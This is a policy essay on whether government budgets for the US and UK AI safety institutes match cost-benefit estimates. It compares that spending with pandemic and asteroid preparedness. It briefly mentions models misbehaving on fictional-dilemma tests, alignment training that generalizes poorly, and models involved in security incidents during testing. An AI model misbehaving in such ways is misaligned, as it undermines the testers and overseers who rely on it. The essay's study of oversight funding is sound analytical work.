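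A jump from $10 million to $1 billion in one year would therefore mostly buy contracts that nobody had time to supervise. Growth to about $30 million in the first year and $80 million to $100 million by the third seems manageable if Congress commits the money in advance. Spending on a secure facility has to start early because it takes years to plan and build, although the CAISI+ proposal cites an estimate that the facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips.

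The existing cost estimates may also be too low. The Institute for Progress assumes that most tests, once built, can run for many years before needing major updates. But the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, found that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that by mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had measured a doubling in 4.7 months, and that models were outgrowing the existing tests. Over a year, those rates would make the tasks nearly three times and nearly six times as long, respectively. Testers facing that pace have to keep rebuilding their tests. The think tank's formula also leaves less than $6 million a year for computing, which may not cover much testing of the largest models.

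### What a bigger budget would not fix

Both institutes depend on companies' goodwill. In the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, staff credited their results to access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave them, including non-public tools and details of safeguards. No law requires the companies to keep providing it. Burnham responded in November by asking developers to be transparent and offering them AISI's testing. An institute that can lose access has a reason to be tactful about what it publishes, even if nobody makes a threat.

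CAISI's findings can also stay secret for political reasons, which limits what extra money for testing can achieve. In May, the Commerce Department removed a page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about this on 26 June (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). The White House has also kept its framework for evaluating the most advanced models private, according to Hiscott and colleagues.

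The science may be the hardest limit on what more money can achieve. A safety method is of little use if it works only in situations like those researchers developed it on. In Anthropic's 2026 paper *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. But in December of that year, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

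Whether more money would help depends on why progress is slow. It should help if researchers have more promising ideas than they can afford to try, but it may add little if they are waiting for one good idea. Even then, public money would still be useful for paying people with no stake in a product to check whether a method works outside the conditions in which its developer tested it.

### Rules instead of budgets

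Some known protections go unused, and more research can't fix that. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that, in many cases, AI companies' "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Requiring companies to use the safeguards they already have could lower the risk at little cost to taxpayers.

American policy currently relies on companies' promises. ABC News reported that President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact in September 2026, and that his administration hasn't said how it will check that they comply. The draft Great American AI Act would require the largest developers to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Britain is considering whether to require operators to report serious AI incidents and near misses under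 its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Requiring such reports would cost little and give governments information that they can't buy.

Who chooses the auditor also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies pick. It proposes an independent body to accredit, fund and assign assessors.

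Government testing reduces risk more when rules require companies to fix the weaknesses it finds, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a fifth of the AI risk comes from people getting past models' safeguards. Government testers find a tenth of the serious weaknesses that companies would have missed, and companies fix half of those in time. The risk falls by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%, which is 20 times the reduction the $84 million centre needs to break even on the superforecasters' estimate. A rule that forced companies to fix every weakness the testers found before release would double the reduction to 2% with the same testing budget. Doubling the budget would do as well only if the testers then found twice as many weaknesses, which is unlikely if they already look for the worst ones first. If companies fixed nothing, testing would not lower the risk at either budget.

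So rules could probably reduce the risk more than extra funding at first, at least in the United States, where the testers have no power to act on what they find. But rules need people to enforce them, and the EU AI Office, which has legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack, still struggles to hire the people to use them. Rules also cost companies money, can delay useful products, and may lock in methods that soon go out of date. Strict rules without competent testers could cause these problems while producing mostly paperwork.

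### How to measure what the money buys

Jones guessed how effective spending would be, and Shulman and Thornley guessed how much their package would lower the risk. Better evidence wouldn't settle the chance of extinction, but it could considerably narrow the range of plausible answers.

The institutes could start by recording, for every serious weakness they find, whether the company already knew about it, whether the company fixed it, how long the fix took, and whether the finding changed a release date. They could publish the record after the fixes, when it would no longer help attackers. If companies had already found all 500 weaknesses on a list, that would suggest the testing adds little, but even 20 that they had missed could justify a much larger team.

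Experiments could measure how much government testing strengthens safeguards. Developers update their models often, so an institute and a company could choose at random which safeguards the government testers examine first. A separate team would then attack all the safeguards, and researchers could compare how many hours each took to break. If government testing raised the typical time from six hours to 60, that would measure the added protection against misuse. The experiment would be less informative about loss of control. The best available evidence on that risk would be whether methods developed with public grants still work in situations their inventors never saw, and whether companies adopt them.

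The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts how the chance of a catastrophe depends on the pace of AI progress. It could also ask them how that chance would change if CAISI received $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion a year, or if testing became compulsory. The answers would still be judgements, and the differences between them might be too small to estimate well. But people who disagree about the size of the risk might agree about what fraction of it money could remove, and the break-even calculations depend on that fraction.

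Britain is about to provide another test. If HM Treasury spreads its extra £120 million over four years, AISI's yearly budget will rise by half. If the number of serious weaknesses that AISI finds and companies fix also rises by half, the institute was probably short of money. If that number hardly rises, something else is holding the institute back, such as access or the supply of researchers. The comparison would have to allow for changes in the models, because weaker safeguards would give testers more to find. The CAISI+ plan includes an independent review of effectiveness in the third year, but officials would have to start collecting the figures before the money arrives, because nobody can reconstruct the baseline afterwards.

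## Why do budgets not follow the calculation?

American agencies must weigh costs and benefits before they issue a major regulation, but Congress can set a budget without doing so. British officials must appraise spending, but only after ministers have divided the total among departments. So Shulman and Thornley's calculation could be correct and still have no formal role in the process that gave CAISI $10 million.

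### Where the rules stop

President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 tells federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which also assembles the president's budget request, reviews the analyses and explains how to do them in Circular A-4. Robinson (2025) reports in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that many analyses lack reasonably complete estimates and that some don't quantify the benefits. Resources for the Future points out that, even when an analysis is complete, in many cases the law doesn't let the agency base its decision on it.

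CAISI writes no regulations, so the order doesn't apply to it. The rules for analyzing spending are in OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, which dates from 1992. Agencies must follow it in any analysis they send OMB to support a budget or a bill, but it doesn't bind Congress. NIST measures what CAISI's extra $16 million would achieve by the number of reports published, and nobody can convert that number into lives saved.

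Few people take an interest in the spending rules. When OMB asked for comments on new drafts of both circulars in 2023, it received 4,492 on the one for regulations and 50 on the one for spending. Only 185 of the 4,492 were both unique and substantive, but that is still far more than 50. Robinson suggests that companies fight regulations because they have to pay for them, while the cost of federal spending is harder to see.

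Congress starts from what it spent last year. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964) that last year's budget is the best guide to this year's, because nobody has time to reconsider every programme from scratch. CAISI's funding fits this pattern, since Congress allowed it up to $10 million in its first year and set the same limit for 2026.

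Appropriators also work within a fixed total for each bill, and the bill that funds CAISI also funds the FBI, federal prisons and NASA, so Congress has to value a programme above whatever it would displace. This explains why Congress doesn't spend Jones's $100 billion, which is more than the entire bill provides. It doesn't explain the $10 million, because the House's 2027 bill sets aside $274.6 million in NIST's research account for projects that individual members chose.

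Members of Congress also want to know how much money an agency needs, which economists' estimates of the value of reducing risk don't show. Representative Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed to do its job.

Britain's Green Book covers spending, but it mostly helps officials choose between ways of doing something that ministers have already decided to do. In the UK government's example of a railway to a new town, officials choosing the signals compare signalling systems but don't have to show that the town needs a railway. Similarly, officials might compare several ways of testing AI models without asking whether testing deserves ten times the money. Ministers settle that in spending reviews, which fix departments' budgets for several years.

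According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), officials should use benefit-cost ratios only to compare options for the same objective, and the department doesn't allocate money by ranking unrelated projects. Even if AI testing returned £60 for every pound spent and a new road returned £2, the Treasury wouldn't automatically move money from the road to the testing.

HM Treasury made this change partly because regional leaders had complained for years that the Green Book held back investment outside London and the south-east. The change could also help AISI, because a benefit-cost ratio below one no longer proves that a project is poor value, and officials must consider benefits that they can't express in money. Officials are also expected to calculate "switching values", which are how far an assumption would have to change before a project stopped being worthwhile.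 A break-even risk reduction is a switching value, so British officials could use one for AI safety under the existing rules.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration updated the American circulars on regulation and spending in November 2023. The Trump administration withdrew the new regulatory guidance in January 2025, and in April OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 spending guidance. These changes affect calculations about catastrophes mainly through the discount rate.

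| Discount rate | Where it applies | Value today of $100 in 10 years | Value today of $100 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US regulations under the withdrawn 2023 guidance | $82 | $55 |
| 3% | Lower US rate for regulations; the rate reviewers have proposed for Britain | $74 | $41 |
| 3.5% | Britain's current headline rate | $71 | $36 |
| 7% | Higher US rate for regulations; standard US rate for spending | $51 | $13 |

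Shulman and Thornley's main estimate already uses a 7% discount rate, so restoring the older rules doesn't weaken it. Two academics recommended the British change in June 2026, and HM Treasury has not yet responded. The change would raise the value of a benefit ten years away by only about 5%.

Other changes affect which decisions need an analysis. Under OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), regulators historically independent of the White House must now submit their rules for the same review as other agencies. But OMB has told agencies to presume that removing a rule triggers no "substantive analytic requirements", according to a memo quoted in Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda*. An agency might therefore have to show that an AI safety rule is worth its cost before introducing it, but could abolish the rule without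 a similar analysis.

The EPA's decision to stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone could be a more important precedent. Cutting these two pollutants has accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for decades, according to Resources for the Future. Newsday reported that W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method for valuing risks to life, called the change "unprecedented". EPA administrator Lee Zeldin replied that the agency would still consider lives saved, according to ABC News (2026).

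The agency treated uncertainty about costs differently. Resources for the Future found that the agency's analysis of the power plant turbine rule spent six lines on that uncertainty and still gave the costs in dollars. AI safety would do badly under the same treatment, because the cost of a testing centre is known to the nearest million and its benefit is a guess. An official who reported only the numbers he trusted would list the centre's cost and no benefit.

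### How uneven life-saving spending already is

Governments don't follow the calculations closely even for risks they understand well. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues used published estimates to calculate the cost per year of life saved for 587 American measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

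The table gives their medians, first in 1993 dollars and then in today's. The last column shows how many deaths a $1 billion AI safety programme would have to prevent to match each median, assuming each prevented death saves 40 years of life.

| Kind of measure | Median cost per life-year, 1993 | In today's money | Deaths that $1 billion must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 | $43,000 | 580 |
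| Preventing injuries | $48,000 | $109,000 | 230 |
| Controlling toxins | $2.8 million | $6.4 million | 4 |
| All 587 | $42,000 | $96,000 | 260 |

At $10 million a life, the same programme breaks even if it prevents 100 deaths. It could therefore pass the official test easily and still be less cost-effective than the median medical treatment, or fail the test badly and still be more cost-effective than the median toxin rule. On the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk, the programme would have to remove about 3.5% of the risk each year to match the median medical treatment, and about 0.02% to match the median toxin rule.

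The collection includes measures that analysts studied but governments never adopted, so it doesn't show exactly how the country spent its money. But Tengs and John Graham later looked at 185 measures and estimated that moving money among them could save about 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost. Seeing that opportunity didn't require a forecast of superintelligence, so the low spending on AI safety looks more like the usual pattern of public spending on safety than a failure specific to AI.

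Who pays probably explains some of the variation. Companies bear most of the cost of a rule on toxins, and that cost never appears in a federal budget, whereas a testing centre needs an appropriation.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters or only for cleaning up afterwards. They combined county election results with records of storm, flood and fire damage and of federal spending, covering about 3,100 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself in other elections, so that places that always flood or always vote Republican would not distort the result, and they also removed national swings.

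Federal disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on the vote. Where relief in the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief.

The preparedness money was nonetheless a very good investment. They estimated its value in four steps:

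1. Spending 1% more on preparedness over two presidential terms lowered disaster damage in the next term by 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million.
3. That 1% cost $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within one term.
4. The protection lasts longer than a term. Allowing for wear and for discounting, each dollar was worth about $15.

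The 0.105% is uncertain, and its margin of error puts the $7.37 between roughly $1.60 and $13. The $7.37 is also an average, so the next project might do less good than the ones already built. Still, the federal government was spending about 16 times as much on relief ($3.05 billion a year) as on preparedness ($195 million).

Projects such as flood barriers won no votes even when they started and finished within one presidential term, so voters probably don't ignore them just because the benefits come under a later president. Bigger projects did no better than small ones. The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost a crop, but not relief that went to public bodies for jobs like clearing debris. CAISI doesn't make direct payments to individuals, so on this evidence a president would gain no votes by expanding it.

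Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Ballot measures to fund disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. The sample wasn't random, so the percentages are rough, but it would take a large error to reverse a 49-point gap.

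Both findings can be true because people taking a survey are told that a governor spent money on prevention, while voters in an election usually don't know. Gilens and colleagues think voters rarely hear about prevention because reporters cover disasters and not the lack of them, and they cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If they are right, a politician who funds prevention quietly would gain nothing, even if most voters would have approved, and publicity could change that incentive. CAISI made publicity harder when it stopped publishing its assessments.

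### Disasters nobody has seen

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that societies neglect rare catastrophes because they can't learn about them from experience. People who overfish a lake see the catch shrink and can agree on limits. Voters have also seen floods, but a catastrophe that has never happened gives no such warning, and a large enough one would leave nobody to learn from it.

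He describes three ways this leads to neglect. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and here they have none. Large death tolls also numb them, so a billion deaths don't feel a thousand times worse than a million. Courts and voters can't punish anybody after a disaster that destroys courts and elections, so the threat of punishment does little to make companies and officials careful beforehand.

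Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about frightening but familiar dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts thought a serious AI disaster by 2050 was nearly twice as likely as the public did, which fits Wiener's expectation.

Other polls suggest that the public is concerned about AI. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and polls in 2026 found that most respondents thought AI was moving too fast. But people may hold these views because they worry about jobs, scams or their children's schoolwork rather than extinction, and support for rules doesn't imply support for funding a laboratory. The disaster surveys are better evidence about spending, because Gilens and colleagues reminded respondents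 that more spending might mean higher taxes, but those respondents were considering floods and epidemics, not AI.

Experience may matter less than Wiener's argument implies. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study which found that people opposed preparedness spending mostly because they lacked information about its advantages, not because they lacked experience with disasters. That study concerned natural disasters, where officials can point to past savings. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so an information campaign would have less evidence to present.

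The polls make public opposition an unlikely reason for small budgets. More likely, the subject wins few votes in either direction, so members of Congress can leave CAISI at $10 million without attracting notice. Wiener warns that precautions against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another, and he wants careful analysis before funding, even for neglected risks.

### Lobbying and competition with China

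AI companies have the money to keep a regulator small. In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political group that would oppose strict AI rules and start with more than $100 million, over ten times CAISI's yearly budget.

AI companies have much more reason to lobby against safety rules than against safety budgets. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. A voluntary testing centre costs OpenAI little, can find flaws in its models, and cannot stop a release. The company might not support a centre that could stop one. So lobbying could well explain why the United States has no binding safety rules, but it is a weak explanation for why CAISI gets $10 million rather than $84 million.

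Lobbying could still hold budgets down indirectly by keeping duties out of the law, because agencies get staff to carry out the duties the law gives them. The EU AI Office, for example, has more than 140 people partly because it has a law to enforce.

The lack of a lobby for AI safety funding may matter as much as the presence of a hostile one. Each project in that $274.6 million has the support of a university or a town, and a member of Congress who can announce the money at home. The benefit of a slightly safer AI model is spread across 340 million people, none of whom gains enough to lobby for it. Advocacy groups did write a letter in April, but they didn't specify an amount.

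Competition with China is the reason politicians give most openly. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Governments in a race have reason to avoid slowing their own companies and to spend money on moving faster, as the United States has done with the Genesis Mission.

The same competition has also helped CAISI, because the administration justified its request for more money partly as a way to strengthen America against foreign competitors.

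Fear of losing to China is a stronger argument against a large safety programme than a small one. A centre with 185 staff would not slow any company down, so fear of China is no reason to refuse it. A rule that kept models off the market until they passed a test might make American companies lose their lead. So might a programme on Jones's scale, because at $330 billion a year it would compete with the companies for researchers and chips.

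### Benefits that no treasury counts

A country that helps prevent a worldwide catastrophe protects everyone, but its own taxpayers pay for it. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States and less than 1% live in Britain, so each government ignores at least 96% of the lives at stake if it counts only its own residents. Economists call it free-riding when a country leaves others to pay for something it benefits from, and this is a good reason to expect the world as a whole to spend too little.

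The fact that most of the benefit goes to people in other countries can't explain why a government spends less than its own residents' safety would justify. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, their programme is worth its cost even if only American lives count and the other 96% of the benefit is ignored.

Free-riding might also occur because one country's safety work makes another's less valuable. If Britain already tests the models that Americans use, and the developers fix the flaws for everyone, another test by CAISI is worth less. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser modelled this problem for military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). In their model, each ally buys defence until the benefit to itself no longer justifies another dollar. The country with the most to lose therefore buys the most, which leaves smaller allies fairly safe, so they pay little. Consistent with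 this, NATO members with larger economies spent a larger share of their income on defence in 1964.

Applied to AI testing, the theory implies that the United States should pay nearly everything, because the same cut in risk is worth about 15 times as much to it as to Britain, based on official values for a life. If every doubling of spending buys the same cut in risk, the United States would want 15 times as much spending as Britain. So if Britain, acting alone, would spend AISI's planned $80 million a year, the United States would spend $1.2 billion. Britain would then have more testing than it was willing to pay for, and would spend nothing.

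Before the October increase, Britain planned to spend eight times as much on AISI as the United States spends on CAISI, so the theory describes the two governments' spending very poorly.

If private money counts, the United States pays far more than Britain, as Olson and Zeckhauser would predict. In 2025 one American foundation, Coefficient Giving, gave more than four times AISI's budget, and the largest AI developers are mostly American too. The American government may in effect be free-riding on American charities and companies. Private spending justifies a smaller public budget up to a point, but a company's own testers have a stake in the product, and a foundation can't pass on classified knowledge about weapons.

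Britain probably also gets benefits from its spending that it doesn't have to share. Most leading models come from American companies that British law can't easily reach, but a respected testing institute gives British officials early access to the models and a larger voice in international talks. The US government has other ways to see what its companies are doing, and can restrict them with export controls.

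Governments sometimes act when analysis shows that the benefits to their own country would exceed the costs, whatever other countries do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described how American analysts in the 1980s found this to be true of cutting the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Reagan administration then backed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited those chemicals. But the analysts could estimate how many cases of skin cancer the cuts would prevent, and industry was developing substitutes. An official preparing a similar analysis of AI has neither a comparable health estimate nor a known remedy.

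### Money after an incident

Britain's extra £120 million for AISI looks like a typical example of a government spending more after a scare. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the announcement followed months of growing concern about OpenAI and Anthropic models that had been involved in security incidents during testing. A year earlier, when there was less to alarm voters, ministers had planned to cut the institute's budget by 9%.

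Healy and Malhotra's data suggest that ordinary disasters don't raise preparedness spending. When damage in a county rose by 1%, relief rose by about 0.07%, and preparedness spending didn't measurably change. National shocks can raise it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, new grants to fire departments, mostly connected with terrorism, roughly doubled preparedness spending per person, from $1.75 in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 in the three before 2004. Over the same period, spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 to $0.53 per person, as money shifted toward terrorism, the most recent shock.

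The AI incidents of 2026 drew attention on the scale of a national shock but left few victims for governments to compensate. Ministers who wanted to be seen responding could do little except pay for prevention or write new rules. That may be why governments funded testing after these incidents, whereas after floods they mostly fund relief.

Other explanations fit the British case too. The Chancellor needed announcements for a Budget due on 28 October. The release of ChatGPT and warnings from researchers had also been enough for ministers to set aside the first £100 million for advanced AI in 2023, before any comparable incident, so spending doesn't require a visible accident.

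It isn't a sufficient one either. The companies involved were American, but the US response in September was a voluntary pact. CAISI still had its old budget in early December, and the administration had requested the increase by the spring, before most of the publicity. A British minister had a date within weeks on which to announce new money, while Congress had not yet agreed on the year's budget.

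The next few years will give better evidence for choosing between these explanations than the announcement did. If AI causes no further alarm and AISI still keeps its larger budget through the next spending review, ministers were probably persuaded by more than the headlines.

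## Do governments spend too little on other rare disasters?

The American government spends about $6.7 billion a year on vaccines, drugs and other medical defences against outbreaks and attacks, about $340 million on finding dangerous asteroids, and about $10 million on CAISI. An explanation for the CAISI figure should also fit the other two, and two possible explanations fit poorly. If doubt about the odds keeps budgets low, pandemic preparedness should be well funded, because pandemics recur and their odds are easier to estimate. If people neglect disasters they have never seen, asteroid defence should get very little money.

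### Pandemics

Shulman and Thornley offer a second calculation for pandemics that doesn't depend on forecasting unprecedented events. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1%. Cutting that risk by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of that size, a fifth of the risk, "seems easily achievable". The $16 trillion may be too low, since Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed toll has passed 1.2 million.

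The figure is smaller for an influenza pandemic. A U.S. House bill cites a 2019 estimate by the president's economic advisers that such a pandemic could cost up to $3.79 trillion. With that loss, the same 0.2-point cut is worth $7.6 billion a year.

The frequency is also less certain than "once a century" suggests. One event in a hundred years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.6%, a 200-fold range that is as wide as the spread of published estimates for AI. Counting the 1918 influenza as a second event raises the lower end to about 0.2%, and at that level a cut of 0.2 percentage points would remove the whole risk. Such pandemics are known to happen, though, while no AI catastrophe has yet occurred.

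In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years, on top of the agencies' ordinary budgets. The White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022) divides the money among five areas:

- $40 billion to develop and manufacture vaccines, treatments, tests and protective equipment
- $28 billion for public health laboratories, staff and early warning
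- $12.1 billion for research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH)
- $6.5 billion for work abroad
- $1.6 billion for the Food and Drug Administration, which approves the products

At $17.6 billion a year, the programme would have broken even by removing 11% of a 1% yearly risk of another Covid.

Congress didn't fund it. The spending law of December 2022 included a bipartisan pandemic act that created a White House office and improved data collection, but it had no major new money for preparedness, according to Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022). It also left out $10 billion that the administration wanted for fighting Covid. Republicans who opposed that smaller request argued that earlier bills had already provided billions, an objection that didn't depend on another pandemic being unlikely.

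The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the federal agency for health emergencies, provides the best measure of current spending. It reports that four health agencies received $6.7 billion in fiscal 2025 for medical countermeasures such as vaccines and antidotes. This sum overstates pandemic spending because it also covers anthrax, chemical weapons and radiation, but it leaves out the military's programmes. The spending would break even if it removed about 4% of the risk of another Covid.

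ASPR estimates that the agencies need $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, twice what they would get if funding stayed flat. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* puts the request for 2027 to 2029 at $53.5 billion, compared with $20 billion under flat funding. Most of the extra money would go to the office that pays companies to develop countermeasures. That office would receive $13.7 billion in 2027, while the president's request for the same budget lines that year totals about $1.7 billion, an eighth as much.

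ASPR had an incentive to estimate its needs generously, and it did not consider competing priorities. Still, its estimate helps test one explanation for CAISI's small budget, that nobody knew how much it needed. The law requires a five-year budget plan for medical countermeasures every year, yet the gap is still $33.5 billion. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the plan lacks a cohesive programme of action and that responsibility is spread too thinly among the agencies for them to set priorities. So a list of needs may not persuade appropriators unless it also shows what to fund first.

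The trend is downward. ASPR's own budget is $3.69 billion this year, according to its *Operating Plan for FY 2026* (2026), and its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would cut that by $355 million. The request would end the main grants that help hospitals prepare for emergencies, worth $240 million a year, and a volunteer medical corps of more than 260,000 people that costs $6 million. An opinion piece in Infection Control Today (2026) reported that NIH's leaders had dropped pandemic preparedness as one of the three main aims of its strategic plan.

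All this happened within six years of a disaster that killed more than a million Americans, so it can't be explained by doubt about whether pandemics occur or by Wiener's point that people neglect what they have never experienced. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters don't reward preparedness fits much better. Doubt about what the money buys also remains a possible explanation, because nobody has measured how much any of these budgets lowers the risk. ASPR reports that its investments had led to 110 approved products by March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024, but like NIST's count of published reports, that figure measures output rather than risk reduction.

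Good evidence that a danger is real may still do a lot to increase funding. Funding Shulman and Thornley's whole list of pandemic measures, at about $30 billion a year, would multiply the countermeasures budget by about five and a half, while funding their AI measures would multiply CAISI's budget by about a hundred. Part of that difference is probably because the countermeasures programmes are much older.

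### Asteroids

No asteroid has killed large numbers of people in recorded history, but astronomers can use craters and sky surveys to make well-founded estimates of how often large ones hit the Earth.

Congress has twice ordered NASA to look for asteroids. In 1998 it required the agency to find 90% of those a kilometre or more across, according to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*. Astronomers had found nearly all of these, about 1,000, by 2010, according to Dagle's *NASA's Planetary Defense Telescope (NEOSM) is Too Important to Cut*, written for an advocacy group. A 2005 law then set a target of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but Congress provided no money for it, according to Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). By January 2019 NASA had found only 40%. The surveys had little money for about five years after the 2005 law,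 so a law to authorize CAISI might not bring it adequate funding either.

The planetary defence budget later grew by more than 4,000% in ten years, by Dreier's count. Posner put it at $4 million a year in 2004, and by 2022 it was around $150 million, according to Popular Science. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $296.7 million for 2024 and a request of $304.2 million for 2026. Most of the money pays for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids, which was still in development in October (NASA, 2026). The administration requested $266.3 million for the telescope in 2026, and Congress provided $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. If NASA's other asteroid work received what the administration requested, the 2026 total is about $340 million.

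The same appropriations bill funds both NASA and CAISI. In the same year and under the same total, the same committees gave one telescope thirty times what they allowed CAISI. They added $34 million to the president's request for the telescope, more than three times CAISI's entire budget. Budget rules and the fixed total therefore can't explain CAISI's $10 million on their own.

The table gives break-even figures in the same form as the earlier ones for the AI institutes, valuing each life at $10 million. For asteroids, it uses the same estimate as Posner, a yearly chance of about 1 in 250,000 that a two-kilometre asteroid hits Earth and kills a quarter of humanity. The last column compares countermeasures with a 1% yearly risk of a pandemic that costs $16 trillion.

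| | CAISI | Asteroid defence | Medical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | $340 million | $6.7 billion |
| Expected American deaths to prevent | 1 | 34 | 670 |
| Cut in each person's yearly risk | 2.9 in a billion | 100 in a billion | 2,000 in a billion |
| Cut in the yearly chance of a global catastrophe | 5.3 in a billion | 180 in a billion | 3,500 in a billion |
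| Share of the estimated risk to remove | 1 part in 200,000 (Ord) | 1 part in 10 (Posner) | 1 part in 24 (Covid-sized) |

Spending on asteroid defence is the hardest of the three to justify, and the table makes it look easier to justify than it is. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid and know it will miss, it no longer adds to the risk. If the surveys have removed 90% of the danger that Posner described, about 34 expected American deaths a year remain, and a $340 million budget would have to prevent all of them to justify its cost.

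The telescope mainly looks for smaller asteroids. If one of these would kill a million Americans by landing in the United States, the programme would have to prevent such a strike once every 29,000 years to justify its budget. Asteroids of about 140 metres hit the Earth less than once in 10,000 years, and the United States covers about 2% of the planet's surface, so one should hit the country less than once in 500,000 years, and most of those strikes would miss the cities.

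Comparing one year's spending with one year's risk is a little unfair, because a catalogue of orbits stays useful for decades. Five years of telescope spending at $300 million a year, spread over 50 years and added to the roughly $80 million a year that NASA projects after 2027, comes to about $110 million a year. To break even, the program would have to prevent 11 expected American deaths a year. That is possible only if the telescope also finds a good part of the remaining large asteroids, and someone would still have to deflect the asteroid or evacuate the area. Counting people in other countries would improve the result considerably, but the standard calculation counts only US residents.

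Congress generously funds NASA's asteroid programme, even though the programme struggles to pass the cost-benefit test that CAISI passes easily on Ord's estimate. Governments clearly do not neglect all unseen disasters, and a scare does not seem necessary for funding to grow. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 had little visible effect on NASA's asteroid budget, which grew mostly when the work suited the agency's larger programmes, such as human spaceflight.

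Several other things probably helped. Planetary defence has strong support in both parties, according to Popular Science, and no industry loses money when NASA finds an asteroid. A telescope is also a specific thing to buy, with a target that anyone can check, and building it brings work to particular places. Four senators (Kelly, Padilla and colleagues 2026) asked for $320 million for NEO Surveyor. Two of them represent California, home of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the mission, whereas no state has a comparable stake in CAISI's safety work.

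Support from Congress has held up for 2027. The administration proposed $18.8 billion for all of NASA, while a Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that the House committee's bill would provide at least $283.7 million for the telescope.

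### Industries that pay for their own oversight

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, spends a little under $1 billion a year, about what Shulman and Thornley propose for AI safety. This spending would break even if it prevented about 100 expected deaths a year. No reactor accident in the United States has been shown to have killed a member of the public by radiation, so nobody can check whether the regulator prevents that many. It is still funded, mostly through fees that the law requires it to charge the companies it licenses. Britain's nuclear regulator also charges the companies it oversees.

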